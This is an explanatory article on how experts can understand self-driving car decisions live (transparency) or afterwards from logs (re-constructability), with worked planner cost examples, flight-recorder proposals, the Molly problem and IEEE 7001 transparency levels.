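# Transparency and re-constructability of self-driving car decisions

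## How a self-driving car chooses a path, and two ways to understand the choice

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. The automated driving system that does this consists of cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), a computer, and software that turns sensor readings into steering and braking. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of driving data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Anyone can watch what such a car does, but finding out why it did so is harder. An expert can try to do this while the software is running or afterwards, from records, and succeeding one way may not mean succeeding the other way. Researchers, manufacturers and regulators disagree about which matters more, or whether either matters much if the car drives safely.

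### From sensor data to a trajectory

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes four stages of the software in the classical design. Perception finds and classifies objects in the sensor data, estimates their positions and speeds, and marks the drivable surface. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a trajectory, a path with a position and speed for each moment of the next few seconds. Control converts the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

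The planner, the part of the software that chooses the trajectory, commonly uses one component to propose candidate trajectories and another to score them (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025, *FLoRA*). *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes this arrangement at Aurora, which builds self-driving trucks. The software proposes a broad set of behaviours, ranks them, starts to follow the best one, and repeats the process with new sensor data many times per second. Each plan reaches several seconds ahead, but the vehicle follows only the first fraction of a second before the software chooses again.

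Take a car that comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane street while a van approaches in the opposite lane. Perception outputs a cyclist and a van, each with a position and a speed. Prediction extends both into the next few seconds. The planner then scores three candidate trajectories: pass the cyclist, follow at the cyclist's speed, or brake to a stop. Suppose the scores are 0.55 for passing, 0.70 for following and 0.20 for braking. The car follows. A moment later the planner scores a fresh set, and if the van has turned off, passing may come out on top. (The numbers are invented, and real planners usually compare more candidates.)

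Engineers can write the scoring rules by hand, or a network can learn them. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned planner from the robotaxi company Motional. One network condenses the scene into a list of numbers, h. A generator produces k candidates, τ₁ to τₖ. Another network, E, combines h with each candidate, and a last layer, R, turns each combination into a single number, the reward: rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ)). The planner outputs the candidate with the largest reward. It learned from 80 hours of expert human driving, so the reward measures how closely a candidate resembles what a human driver would do. An engineer can see that "follow" received 0.70, but the planner gives no reason for that number, and no entry in h is labelled "van".

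### One network from camera to path

An end-to-end model is one trained neural network that turns sensor data into a trajectory, without separately designed stages. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, gives Motional's reasons for moving toward such models. In a staged pipeline, each stage passes on only the information that engineers selected for it, small errors in perception grow on their way to the planner, and hand-written rules become brittle as they multiply. Hu grants that the staged pipeline is easier to interpret and debug, but adds that debugging gets harder as rules conflict and interact in unforeseen ways. A planner can therefore be hard to understand even when each of its rules is readable.

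Alpamayo, a family of models from the chip maker NVIDIA, illustrates how the change affects the cyclist example. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the model receives camera images and the car's last 16 positions, covering 1.6 seconds. It outputs 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second over 6.4 seconds of driving. Before producing these pairs, it generates a short text that links the driving decision to its causes. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how a second component then starts from random noise and refines it step by step into the accelerations and curvatures. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that one pass takes 99 milliseconds, just under the usual limit of 100. The model has driven a test vehicle through city streets.

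Behind the cyclist, Alpamayo might well output a trajectory that follows the cyclist, but it would not also output lower-scored options to pass or brake. An engineer can sample several trajectories from the same scene, and *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) sampled 16 per frame from Alpamayo 1.5, but the released model exposes no cost, confidence or likelihood to rank them by. The engineer can instead read the text the model generates, but the reason given there may or may not be the one that determined the path.

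In practice the two designs overlap. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a system as end-to-end when training optimises the whole mapping for the final driving output, and note that many such systems represent objects, maps and other structure internally. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) places the company's own software between the two designs. Training runs through all of the software, but objects and road elements stay explicit, and a separate layer on the car checks the trajectories that the learned part produces.

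Companies have a stake in how sharply people draw the contrast. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end architecture, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual story of two opposed philosophies greatly exaggerates the difference. An expert who wants to understand a decision learns less from whether a system is called end-to-end than from which named quantities its designers kept and whether the trajectory depends on them.

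### Understanding the choice live or afterwards

Transparency here means an expert's ability to understand a system's internal process while it is running. When the car is behind the cyclist, the expert is a test engineer or a safety driver ready to take over, and has a few seconds to understand the choice. The expert needs a live feed from the software showing the detected objects, the three candidate paths, their scores, and ideally the factors that raised or lowered those scores. The system is transparent if the expert can tell, before the car moves, that it will follow the cyclist rather than pass and that the van is the reason. The expert should also be able to notice in time if the cyclist is missing from the detected objects.

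Re-constructability is the ability to work out afterwards, from records, how a system reached a particular output. Suppose the car had passed and clipped the cyclist. An accident investigator, an insurer or a developer, who may not have been in the car, would have weeks rather than seconds to find out why it chose to pass. They would depend on the log, which is the time-stamped record of sensor data, internal states and commands that the vehicle stores, and often on a copy of the exact software version. In a recommendation that the University of York cites, the UK's National Physical Laboratory asked for systems that investigators can interrogate after an incident, with key data from before, during and after it. The decision is re-constructable if an independent engineer can show from the records which options the planner had, how it scored them and which factors determined its choice.

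Sometimes nobody is there to follow the software live, and only records can help explain its choice afterwards. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes the International Telecommunication Union's "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, without witnesses.

Kenny and colleagues tested a situation close to the cyclist example on private ground. A Motional car with the learned planner approached a cyclist several times and reliably stopped. The safety driver assumed that it stopped because it had detected the cyclist. A display of the concepts on which the planner's choice depended showed "close to cyclist" at below 1%, which made the driver more cautious but could not explain why the car was stopping. Later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner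 lacked suitable input features for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the rider. A separate rule-based system overruled the planner. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, which reported the work's publication in *Nature* in September 2026, credits the live explanations with uncovering the fault. According to the paper, the later analysis identified the cause after the live explanations had warned the driver.

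The opposite case, readable live and incomplete afterwards, appears in a simulated warehouse robot. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, designed a decision framework called TRACE that sets out the detected objects, the chosen action, the alternatives and the reason in each decision cycle, ten times a second. An engineer at a screen could in principle follow along. Temel counts a decision as reconstructable only if the log holds the action, the alternatives and the rationale, and reports that 98.1% of 500 cycles qualified. Truncated rationales and timeouts spoiled the rest. (Temel also gives the number of failures as 23, which would make the share 95.4%. Either way the result owes much to the failure rates that Temel built into the simulation.)

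*ROCAS* (2024) looks for the causes of accidents involving Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, by replaying recorded messages. These messages contain the position and orientation of each road user, which an engineer could also read while the software runs. PilotNet, which Guan and colleagues treat as the modern reference point for early end-to-end driving, maps camera images straight to steering. An investigator has no record of what PilotNet received unless someone stored the images.

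| | Re-constructable afterwards | Not re-constructable afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent while running | Apollo with its messages recorded: readable scene data, available for replay | TRACE in the cycles with a truncated rationale: readable design, incomplete record |
| Not transparent while running | Motional's test car at the cyclist: the driver misread the stop, later analysis found the cause | PilotNet without stored images: no named intermediate steps, nothing to rerun |

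Each cell describes a system in a particular configuration, and a small change can move the system to another cell. For example, Apollo belongs in the top right when its recorder is switched off. Apollo's place on the left is also a matter of degree, because readable messages between stages do not make every network inside a stage readable.

### Repeatable and deterministic

A drive is repeatable if it comes out the same when someone sets up the same situation again. Software is deterministic if it always gives the same output for exactly the same inputs and starting state. Alpamayo illustrates the difference, because two passes over identical camera images can start from different noise and end in different trajectories. If an engineer saves the noise and feeds it in again, the noise becomes one of the inputs, which removes that source of variation.

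Even with deterministic software, a drive can't be repeated exactly, because a real cyclist's movements, the light and the timing of the sensors are never all the same twice. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) summarises a European Commission workshop whose research questions included whether the AI components of vehicles behave repeatably, on a test track or in traffic.

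A drive that nobody can repeat may still be re-constructable. Suppose "follow" had beaten "pass" by 0.70 to 0.69, but on a second attempt the cyclist rides a hand's width further to the right and the car passes. The log of the first drive still holds the candidates and their scores, so an investigator can still work out why the car followed. Repetition also doesn't explain a decision by itself. Motional's car stopped for the cyclist repeatedly, and the driver's explanation was wrong each time. Without repeatability, staging the scene again may produce a different drive, so the investigator has one less way to check the answer and must rely more on the log. The log has to include any random numbers the software used if the investigator wants to run the software again.

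### The same words in other hands

"Re-constructability" has no standard definition. Temel tests whether the log contains three items. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which is about AI agents in business processes, requires the whole chain from what the system observed, through how it acted, to who or what authorised the action. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) grades each property of a decision on a scale from fully fillable to opaque. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) has the least demanding definition, under which a decision is reconstructable once an auditor can recover its steps and put them in order. It reserves a higher level for re-running a step with a changed action to find out what caused the result. An ordered list of steps would not be enough in the cyclist example, because an investigator also needs to know why one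 candidate path outscored another.

Traceability is a narrower term, which Pang and colleagues use for the source and version of a piece of evidence. A traceable log might therefore show which lidar scan produced the cyclist's position but leave the scores unexplained. Omeiza and colleagues use explainability to mean a system's ability to support explanations in text, speech or images. They call a technique interpretable if its intended audience, mostly developers, can make sense of it directly. Neither term specifies whether the understanding comes during or after the drive.

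The term "transparency" varies most in meaning. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) compares two official lists of requirements. The European Commission's guidelines list transparency as its own item, whereas the American standards institute NIST pairs it with accountability and lists "explainable and interpretable" separately. Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* calls for transparency towards five audiences, including accident investigators, who must be able to trace the process that led to a crash. This last requirement is the same as re-constructability. The IEEE's transparency standard also covers investigators.

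Transparency can also mean explaining the software's decisions to passengers. The German Aerospace Center, DLR (2025), studied in-car displays meant to do this and so strengthen users' trust and acceptance. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, set the stricter goal of trust that matches what the car can do, and warn against both too much trust and too little. A passenger in Motional's car would probably have accepted the message "stopping for cyclist". The message would have been true of the car as a whole but badly misleading about the planner, which had picked a path into the rider. An expert needs to know about that path, so a study showing that explanations reassure passengers is not evidence that experts understand the software.

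## The case for experts following the software as it drives

An examiner who judged Motional's test car only by whether it stopped would have passed it, even though its planner had chosen paths into the cyclist. A record can only explain an injury after it happens, but an engineer who learns during a test that the planner mishandles cyclists can keep the car off public roads until the problem is fixed. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) calls for monitoring data to be available in real time, for safe decisions during the drive, as well as for later analysis.

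A self-driving car can behave well for a long time even when its decisions are made for bad reasons. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, once with settings meant to share risk fairly and once with settings that minimised only the risk to the car itself. Within a single scenario the difference was hardly noticeable. Over all 2,000, the settings that considered only the car's risk caused more than twice as much harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users (3.41 against 1.50, where 1 is the greatest possible injury to one person). An engineer who could read the settings would notice the problem in a minute, while a roadside observer would have to watch a great many drives.

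Readable software also leaves less to guess later. If every step of the calculation has a meaning, then the calculation is the reason for the decision. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, claim this advantage for their own design, in which investigators could look up after an accident why the car behaved as it did. (The car must have stored the calculation, of course.)

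The argument for having experts follow the software as it drives is strongest for test drives, because a fault that an engineer finds in one car is also present in every other car with the same software. It doesn't require an expert to follow every car all the time. Planners choose a new path about ten times a second, and nobody can check them at that rate.

### Readable by design or explained afterwards

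An engineer who can't follow a neural network can add a second model to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued against this wherever a wrong decision does serious damage. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants models that are interpretable from the start and so need no separate explanation. Designers usually achieve this by restricting a model's form so that people in the field can follow it. For instance, a model might consist of a few if-then rules, or its output might only ever rise when a certain input rises.

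Rudin argues that a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually determined the output, and even a perfect match in outputs doesn't guarantee that. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. Criminal history correlates with race in the data, so a rule based on race could reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses race. The safety driver's explanation of the stops in Motional's car failed in the same way.

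Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable, at least when the data are a table of meaningful quantities. This supposed trade-off is the usual defence of black boxes. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending and that takes more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, whereas readable results let the team find mistakes in the data and improve the predictions considerably. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also advises aiming for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and says that most people never try.

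In driving, Rudin's criticism has held up better than the advice. In 2025, AIthena, a European research project on explainable driving software, was still using saliency maps, which are images that highlight the pixels that mattered to a network's output. The project's report, *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues, 2025), calls them a standard approach but says they fail to show how the network reaches a decision. Rudin had made that objection with a photograph of a husky, for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked much like the map for "transverse flute". Meanwhile, Motional, Tesla and others have moved toward larger networks with fewer readable parts.

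Rudin's evidence covers only part of a self-driving car. A planner that works from a list of positions and speeds has the kind of input on which simple models did well, but recognising a cyclist in a camera image is a different problem. Rudin grants that deep networks bring major gains in computer vision, but maintains that designers can make them somewhat readable without losing accuracy.

### Interfaces, ranked rules and costs

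The least demanding design that engineers can read is the staged pipeline, which produces a list of objects and forecasts of their movement that an engineer can compare with the road. If a cyclist is missing from the list, the fault is in perception. If the list is right but the forecast has the cyclist turning into a wall, the fault is in prediction. If both are right and the path is still bad, the engineer should look at the planner. This shows which stage failed but not why, since the stages themselves can remain opaque.

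Ranked rules also make the planner readable. Suppose it has three rules, from highest to lowest: don't injure anyone, don't cross a solid line, and don't hold up traffic. The planner compares possible manoeuvres on the highest rule first and moves down only to break ties. If the car is behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, passing breaks the second rule and following breaks only the third, so the car follows. An expert can explain that choice in one sentence.

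The car would also follow for as long as the line lasts. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar real case, in which Tesla's software stayed behind a slow cyclist on a no-passing road while a human driver overtook illegally. Geisslinger and colleagues add that rules of this kind ignore probabilities, can conflict in many ways, and have to be written in advance for every unusual situation. Taken literally, the ranking above would require the car to accept any delay to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of injury.

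A cost function assigns a number to each drawback of a path, and the planner chooses the path with the lowest total. It can therefore choose a slightly riskier path if that path is much faster. The designers have to write down how much time saved justifies a given risk, which is uncomfortable but lets an expert see the trade-off.

### The risk cost function, worked for the cyclist

Geisslinger and colleagues proposed their cost function in 2021 and developed it further in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), which a journal published in 2023. For a candidate trajectory u, the risk to person i is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do:

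Rᵢ(u) = pᵢ(u) · Hᵢ(u)

Harm runs from 0 to 1. It stands for the probability of a serious injury, which the software estimates from the masses, speeds and angle of the collision with a formula fitted to American crash data. The formula distinguishes people inside vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, and deliberately ignores age and sex. Three terms then turn the risks to n people into a cost:

- Total risk: B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n
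- Equal treatment: E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people
- Priority for the worst-off: M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ, where the exponent γ shrinks the term to roughly the size of the others

The 2021 version used plain sums for B and E. The later version divides each sum by the number of people or pairs, so that the balance between the terms doesn't shift whenever another pedestrian appears.

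Each term alone can recommend something absurd. Total risk prefers a 50% chance of the greatest harm to one person over a 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each of two. Equal treatment prefers two certain deaths to a tiny risk for only one of two people. The worst-off term looks at harm and ignores probability, so it would rather inflict a certain harm of 0.99 on a whole crowd than accept a 1% chance of harm 1 to a single person. The planner therefore uses a weighted sum:

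Risk cost = 0.53·B + 0.12·E + 0.35·M

Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey in which 247 people chose between pairs of risky situations. Most of them were men in their twenties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented. (A fourth term gives less weight to the risk of people who break traffic rules. Geisslinger left it out of the simulations because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.)

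In this example, the car is again behind the cyclist, with the van approaching. The numbers below are invented, γ is 10, and risks and costs are in ten-thousandths, so a 2% chance of harm 0.60 is a risk of 0.012, written as 120. A collision with the cyclist does not harm the car's passenger. The last component is a cost for lost speed, which is one unit for every km/h below a target of 50 km/h. The cyclist is riding at 20 km/h.

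| | Pass | Follow | Brake to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to cyclist | 2% × 0.60 = 120 | 1.3% × 0.20 = 26 | 0.6% × 0.10 = 6 |
| Risk to car passenger | 3% × 0.40 = 120 | 0.1% × 0.30 = 3 | 0.1% × 0.20 = 2 |
| Risk to van driver | 3% × 0.10 = 30 | 0.1% × 0.10 = 1 | 0.1% × 0.10 = 1 |
| Total risk, × 0.53 | 90 → 47.7 | 10 → 5.3 | 3 → 1.6 |
| Equal treatment, × 0.12 | 60 → 7.2 | 16.7 → 2.0 | 3.3 → 0.4 |
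| Worst-off, × 0.35 | 60.5 → 21.2 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Risk cost | 76.1 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Speed cost | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| **Sum** | **76.1** | **37.3** | **52.0** |

The car follows. Based on risk alone, it would have stopped, but the speed penalty for stopping is 20 units higher than for following, and the risk is only 5.3 units lower. Passing scores worse because of the van, which accounts for more than half of the total risk and also keeps the car close to the cyclist.

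If the van now turns off, the car can swing wider, which cuts the chance of hitting the cyclist while passing to 0.5% and the risk to 30. With only the cyclist and the passenger to count, the cost of passing is 8.0 for total risk, 3.6 for equal treatment and 21.2 for the worst-off, or 32.7 in total after rounding. The cost of following is now 40.0, of which 30 is for lost speed, so the car passes. An expert with these figures on a screen could have predicted the change, and could also object to it. Almost two thirds of the cost of passing comes from the worst-off term, which ignores probability, and raising that term's weight from 0.35 to 0.5 would keep the car behind the bicycle.

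The full planner also removes any candidate above a limit on acceptable risk before it compares the rest. If every candidate is above the limit, the planner minimises the risk cost and ignores speed and comfort. Geisslinger simulated a car behind a slow scooter with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtook because the cost function increasingly favoured overtaking as the car fell further below its target speed. With a limit of one in ten million, the car stayed behind, although nobody had written a rule about overtaking.

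### Where the readable part ends

Suppose the van hasn't turned off and the perception network has missed it. The planner then computes the same figures as for the empty road, 32.7 against 40.0, and pulls out in front of the van. Every line of the calculation is correct. An expert who looks up from the screen may notice that the van is missing from the list of objects, but can't tell from the cost function why the network missed it.

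Geisslinger acknowledges that the collision probabilities cover only the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions of where other road users will be. They leave out uncertainty about detecting or locating an object, partly because perception relies on networks that are themselves black boxes. If the software misses a van, someone watching the calculated risk therefore wouldn't see even a small probability of hitting it. The prediction network can also assign some probability to places off the road, which leads the planner to underestimate the probability of a collision on the road.

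It is also easier to read a planner's settings than to predict their effects. When Geisslinger tightened the limit on acceptable risk from one in ten thousand to one in a million, in a version of the planner without the three risk terms, the average risk rose by about a fifth. The simulation exaggerates such effects because its traffic never brakes for a slow car, but the result is still a reason not to approve a planner from its parameters alone.

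An engineer can read the arithmetic and still not know whether the weights are right or what justifies the 0.53. Suryana and colleagues cite a criticism by Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) that the risk planner lacks transparency about how the principles were selected, how it resolves conflicts between them, and how the results fit the law and public expectations. That is a fair complaint about the justification of the design, but an expert can still follow a given decision.

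End-to-end models such as Alpamayo don't produce the risk and cost values needed for a table like the one above. Developers have tried to restore some readability with concept displays, such as Motional's CW-Net, or with models that output reasons in words. The philosopher Mihály Héder argues that this kind of opacity is unavoidable. A defender of transparency can answer that companies choose how much of the car one network controls. They could at least keep the planner readable, provided a readable planner drives well enough, but Rudin's evidence from courts and power grids can't show that it does.

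### A readable layer on top

It takes less work to leave the planner as it is and add a readable evaluation of its output. Suryana and colleagues built one for a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road with no oncoming traffic. It scores each candidate trajectory from three points of view: a policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants distance and dislikes having a car behind for long. The trajectory gets a score between 0 and 1 from each point of view at every moment, and the evaluation averages these scores over time and combines them with adjustable weights. Suryana and colleagues say that it works with both end-to-end and staged planners, and that regulators could use it without seeing the source code.

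With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap ranked best of the four candidates, and staying behind ranked worst. That is an odd result for a method that gives the cyclist a third of the weight. The cause may be that the formula averages over time. A close pass lasts only a few moments, so it adds little to the average, whereas following adds a penalty for both driver and cyclist at every step. The layer is readable enough for an outsider to find this weakness, which is an advantage. Small changes in the weights also switched the preferred trajectory abruptly, so whoever sets them has considerable influence over the choice.

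However, the layer doesn't explain the planner. Suryana and colleagues present it as a way to evaluate planners' outcomes, and also suggest working backwards from a chosen trajectory to the weights that could have led to it. For an end-to-end model, such weights would fit the trajectory without necessarily reflecting how the network chose it. The network may never have computed anything like "cyclist comfort", just as the model in Rudin's example never used race.

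AIthena's motion planner has the same difficulty. One network proposes a trajectory, and readable rules then check and adjust it, for example to make sure the car can physically drive it. Aranjuelo and colleagues say the rules make the system more transparent but admit that it "still does not give an explicit output why" the network chose a particular trajectory. In a simulated left turn, the car crossed the boundaries of its route. The team traced this to the training data, in which the example driver had cut the same corner. The rules did not correct the error because they did not include the route's boundaries.

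The project also tried to use readable features to estimate how far to trust a learned planner in a given situation. The measure describes the scene in terms such as "approaches intersection" or "vehicle ahead", and rates the planner's competence as high if the scene is simple and the training data covered similar ones. Aranjuelo and colleagues tested it on a planner trained in Singapore and driven on data from Boston. Higher competence ratings went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only about −0.1. The measure therefore accounted for roughly 1% of the variation, and a safety driver who relied on it would learn very little about the next path.

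There is a better case for layers that block dangerous trajectories, because they can prevent harm without anyone understanding the planner. This weakens the argument that prevention requires transparency, but only for dangers the layer's designers anticipated. Such a layer can also hide the need for a repair, as the rule-based system in Motional's car did.

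## The case for reconstructing decisions afterwards

Tests and live displays won't catch every fault, so some self-driving cars will injure people. A court may then have to decide who was to blame, an insurer must decide whether to pay, and engineers must find out what to repair in every other car with the same software. They all want to know what caused that particular collision. If a car clips a cyclist while passing, it helps the cyclist little to learn that cars of this type nearly always leave enough room.

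Investigators can't repeat that collision, because the cyclist is in hospital, the van has driven off, the light has changed, and the company may already have updated the software. Dents and skid marks remain, but the planner's scores for its candidate paths disappear within a tenth of a second unless the car stores them. The car therefore has to record the evidence as the event happens.

### Why unrepeatable drives need records most

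A log matters more for finding the cause of a decision when the software might not make that decision again. If a drive were perfectly repeatable, an investigator could, instead of relying on a log, rebuild the scene on a test track with a dummy on a bicycle, load the same software, and watch the car make the same mistake as often as they liked.

If the drive isn't repeatable, the investigator can't rely on re-running it to find out what went wrong. Suppose a car fails to brake for a child at a certain crossing once in 1,000 approaches, and has just injured a child this way. An investigator who stages the approach 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. In 10,000 runs they would see about ten failures. Say that in seven of these the software detected the child too late, and in three it detected her in time but predicted that she would wait at the kerb. Engineers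 could repair both faults, but they wouldn't know which one caused this injury. If different companies supplied the detector and the prediction software, both will want to know, and they need a log from that day to find out.

Staged runs do show how common a fault is, which engineers can't learn from the log of a single collision. Randomness can also make the explanation less satisfying. The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, acknowledges in the *Transparency* principle of its *Ethically Aligned Design* guidelines that a task performed non-deterministically "may defy simple explanation". If Alpamayo steered too close to a cyclist after an unlucky draw of random noise, a complete log might show only that the model sometimes produces such a path and did so that day. Engineers would at least know to investigate the model rather than the brakes.

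### A flight recorder for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Their "ethical black box" would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could discover how and why a robot caused an accident. They saw it as essential for establishing responsibility and doubted that the public would trust robots without it. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robot Accident Investigation* that the box is called "ethical" because it would be unethical not to have one.

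In a blog post, Winfield based the case for transparency on what he called a "radical proposition", that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a decision. He also thought it should be illegal to operate such a system without something like a flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) calls for a single mandatory standard for these recorders in driverless cars.

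Aviation is an attractive comparison because larger aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. Modern ones store more than 1,000 different measurements, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). The paper contains a draft standard for a similar recorder in robots that interact with people. The robot sends its sensor readings, commands and decisions to the box, which sends nothing back and so can't influence the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, the box overwrites its oldest records. Each record includes both the box's time and the robot's, because the two clocks may differ. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, an unnoticed half-second difference would put its reconstructed position off by about seven metres.

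Two details of the draft would worry an investigator. Its checksum, a short code computed from a record's contents, reveals accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately altered a record could compute a new checksum to match. The field for each decision and the reason for it is also optional, as are the fields for every sensor, so a manufacturer could comply with the draft and still leave out the information that Winfield's proposition requires.

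### Molly and the missing witness

In the Molly problem, an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly and nobody sees it, so there is nobody to ask about the collision. The question is what should happen next. The scenario came out of a focus group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* presents it as an alternative to the trolley problem, the older puzzle about whom to harm when harm is unavoidable. Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the group, told Swissinfo that the aim was to get people to think about which information matters and how much an AI system must be able to explain.

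ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) says the developer would have to show whether and when the software detected Molly, when it classified her as a pedestrian, and what it predicted she would do and how accurately. The developer would also have to show what other hazards the software was tracking and why its response ended in a collision. The answers might clear the developer if they showed that the car had perceived everything correctly, reacted in time and had no better option. If the fault involved a sensor, the manufacturer would need to know whether the sensor had malfunctioned or the car had used it wrongly, and the supplier might then have to trace the fault further back.

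The ITU report also stresses that the car must first detect that it has hit someone. This is easy to overlook because flight recorders don't have the same problem, since an airliner crash is always noticed. A car that hits a small child and drives on may overwrite the only record of the collision before anyone knows it happened.

In a related survey, most people expected driverless cars to stop after a collision, call the police and record the scene. They apparently didn't know that the cars lacked some of these abilities and might not be legally required to have them. Respondents said they would pay for the technology, but their willingness to pay was lower than their stated preference for cars that had it. According to the report, this gap suggests that the market alone may not deliver the technology. Balcombe (2021) adds that an overwhelming majority strongly expected developers to make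 self-driving software explainable. These findings suggest that people would react badly to hearing "we don't know why" after a real incident, but they don't show that software can meet the public's expectations.

### IEEE 7001, level by level

The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* states that the basis of a decision "should always be discoverable". The standard IEEE 7001-2021 builds on that principle and sets out levels of transparency that an assessor can test in all kinds of autonomous systems, including cars. The IEEE uses "transparency" both for understanding a system's behaviour as it happens and for tracing a decision afterwards, and the standard's levels for investigators concern the tracing.

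*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that distinguishes five groups with different needs: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system is scored separately for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, so it can score high for one group and low for another. For investigators the levels are cumulative, so a system at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The paper gives a shortened version for robots, which is easiest to follow using the example of the car that clipped a cyclist while passing.

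Level 1 requires a device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident and can play it back. A camera might be enough. The investigator would see the car pull out and the gap to the bicycle shrink, as a witness on the pavement would.

**Level 2** adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs (in a car, the steering, throttle and brakes). The investigator could check whether the lidar had picked up the cyclist and when the car began to steer. The log would still not show what the software did in between.

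**Level 3** requires the log to follow an open or industry standard and to include high-level decisions, so it would now contain "pass". In 2021 no such standard existed for robots in general, but the car industry had one for event data recorders, which keep a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash.

**Level 4** adds the reasons for those decisions. If the planner scores its candidates, the log might show that passing the cyclist scored better than following because the software predicted that the cyclist would keep further to the right. The recorder needs access to internal processes that robots don't normally expose to outside software, so a manufacturer would have to design that access into the car.

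**Level 5** requires the designers to give investigators tools for visualising the log. An investigator who receives a huge file of coordinates and has no way to display them depends on the manufacturer to interpret it.

Winfield and colleagues try out the draft on two invented products. RoboTED is a teddy bear with cameras for eyes, an internet connection and motorised limbs. A risk assessment found that investigating an accident would be nearly impossible without a data log. Adding one brings the bear to level 2. The other product, a vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes made by a company called nextVac, needs level 3. Its designers decide against levels 4 and 5 because the machine has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, a self-driving car needs both levels because it has many behaviours and neural networks have learned much of what it does.

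However, the standard doesn't require a car to reach the higher levels. A system complies with the draft if it achieves level 1 for a single group, and level 1 for users is a manual. A driverless car with a good manual and no recorder could therefore count as compliant. Winfield and colleagues warn that saying only that a system complies would be misleading, and they want designers to choose the levels after assessing what harm the system could do. The working group also deliberately set the higher levels beyond existing practice, so a low score in 2021 didn't indicate unusual carelessness.

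### What lawyers need and engineers don't

After an engineer has found and repaired a fault, a lawyer still has to connect it to a claim. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger explain in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest* that someone who sues the manufacturer must generally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Someone who sues the user must generally prove that the user broke a duty and that this caused the harm. The burden of proof is on the injured person, who usually knows least about the software.

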